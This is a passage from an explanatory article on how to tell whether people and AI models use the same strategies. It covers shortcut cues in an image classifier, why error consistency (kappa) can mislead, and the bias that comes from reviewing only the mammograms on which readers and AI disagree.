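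People are thought to judge whether an outline is closed by following the line around the whole shape, but the network may not have done the same. A second network, which could only combine information within patches of 33 by 33 pixels, could not follow the outline around and was still almost 90% accurate. In the training images, all the distracting lines had long segments, so a loose end on a short segment showed that the main outline was open.

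The next test used drawings altered so that the different methods would give different answers. The original network still did well when the distracting lines had short segments, while the patch network failed, so the original network wasn't relying heavily on the same clue. But its performance fell almost to chance when the lines had a different thickness or colour, differences that would hardly trouble a person. It seems to have used a third method that the experiments did not reveal.

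The same approach would work for mammograms. If a ragged margin and a certain texture usually occur together, researchers need images with only one of the two, which they could find in a larger collection or create by careful editing.

### Are similar errors necessary for similar strategies?

Geirhos and colleagues are right that similar errors aren't sufficient to show similar strategies. Their claim that similar errors are necessary is harder to defend. They use it in the same paper to support a stronger claim, that an error consistency of zero implies two parties are not using the same strategy.

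Unlike a computer program that always gives the same answer to the same input, a person may answer differently when shown the same image twice. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of being right on every image, and only random lapses cause mistakes. If they read all the images twice, the mistakes in the two readings will be unrelated and kappa will be zero, even though the same person used the same strategy both times.

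In general, if q is a reader's chance of being right on a particular image, and the reader's lapses on different occasions are unrelated, the expected kappa between two readings by that person is

κ = variance of q / (mean of q × (1 − mean of q))

The variance measures how much q differs from image to image. The reader in each row of this table has an average accuracy of 80%.

| Reader's chance of being right | Kappa between two readings |
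|---|---|
| 80% on every image | 0 |
| 90% on half of the images, 70% on the other half | 0.06 |
| 100% on 60% of the images, 50% on the rest | 0.38 |
| 100% on 80% of the images, 0% on the rest | 1 |

Every reader except the last is somewhat inconsistent, and this noise lowers kappa most when the images are similar in difficulty. Two radiologists who look for exactly the same signs could therefore have a kappa near zero on a set of equally subtle cancers.

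Geirhos and colleagues also interpret a kappa above zero as a sign of similar strategies and one below zero as a sign of "inverse" strategies. The study of 800 women is a counterexample to the first interpretation, because its kappa of 0.18 is not evidence of shared strategies within either group. A kappa below zero doesn't necessarily indicate inverse strategies either, because a difference in thresholds alone can produce one.

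Their experimental conclusions depend less on this general claim, because they also compared people with each other. On the conflict images, kappa was much lower between people and ResNet-50 than between people. Human inconsistency can't easily explain that gap, because it lowers the kappa between two people as well. Unequal accuracy remains a better alternative explanation.

### Reviewing only the discordant cases

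Looking only at discordant cases, where the reader and the model disagree, can suggest the wrong feature. The invented mammogram study from the beginning has 32 discordant cancers. The reader found 16 from South with ragged margins, and the model, which uses only the hospital's name, found 16 from North with smooth margins.

Margin and hospital are unrelated among all 100 cancers, but selecting only these 32 discordant ones makes the two perfectly correlated. The model missed every ragged cancer among the 32 and found every smooth one, so a reviewer who saw only those could easily conclude that it has trouble with ragged margins. The concordant cases show that it doesn't, because they include 64 ragged cancers from North that the model found and 4 smooth ones from South that it missed.

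In the study by van Winkel and colleagues, 14 radiologists described 26 discordant cancers but no concordant ones. They often called the cancers hard to see, with indistinct margins or irregular shapes, but many cancers that readers and AI both find may look like that too. To learn whether these properties have anything to do with the disagreement, the radiologists would also have to describe cancers that readers and AI had both found or both missed.

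Selection may explain why the cancers that people missed looked more suspicious on review than those the AI missed. Suppose readers and the AI use the same features and threshold, but readers' impressions vary. A reader then disagrees with the AI only when their impression happens to fall on the other side of the threshold from the evidence. The cancers that only the AI finds therefore have evidence above the threshold, which is stronger than the evidence for those that only the reader finds.

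When 14 new radiologists look at these cancers, the effects of slips and luck mostly average out. The cancers that the first readers missed will then look more suspicious than those the AI missed, which is what van Winkel and colleagues found. This pattern could occur even if the readers and the AI used the same features, and the study would need repeat readings to rule that out.

Like adjudicators, reviewers should not know who made the mistake. If they know that an AI missed a cancer, for example, they may look for something that would confuse a computer. Van Winkel and colleagues hid this from both the 14 radiologists and the one who measured the lesions.

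The 14 radiologists knew that people and AI had probably disagreed on the cases, which van Winkel and colleagues think may have made the radiologists more inclined to suspect cancer. The researchers argue that the difference between the two groups of cases is probably real because the radiologists didn't know which group a case belonged to. This answers the concern about bias well, but it doesn't address the effect of slips and luck.

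Knowing the answer can also make a sign easier to see. In the study by Choi and colleagues, radiologists first read one mammogram as normal, missing an 8 mm cancer that was one of four found only by the AI. After the AI marked a suspicious area and an ultrasound scan showed a mass there, a second look at the mammogram revealed a subtle distortion. To test whether radiologists can use that distortion, researchers would have to show the mammogram to other radiologists without the mark, mixed in with ordinary mammograms.

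A better review would draw cases from all four cells of the table, for women with and without cancer, and show them in random order without the diagnosis, the AI's marks or the original answers. Reviewers would describe each image before learning anything else about it. If the researchers include a larger share of discordant cases than the original study had, they also need to weight the results to correct for this. Otherwise, a property that is common only in discordant cases will seem common in all cases.
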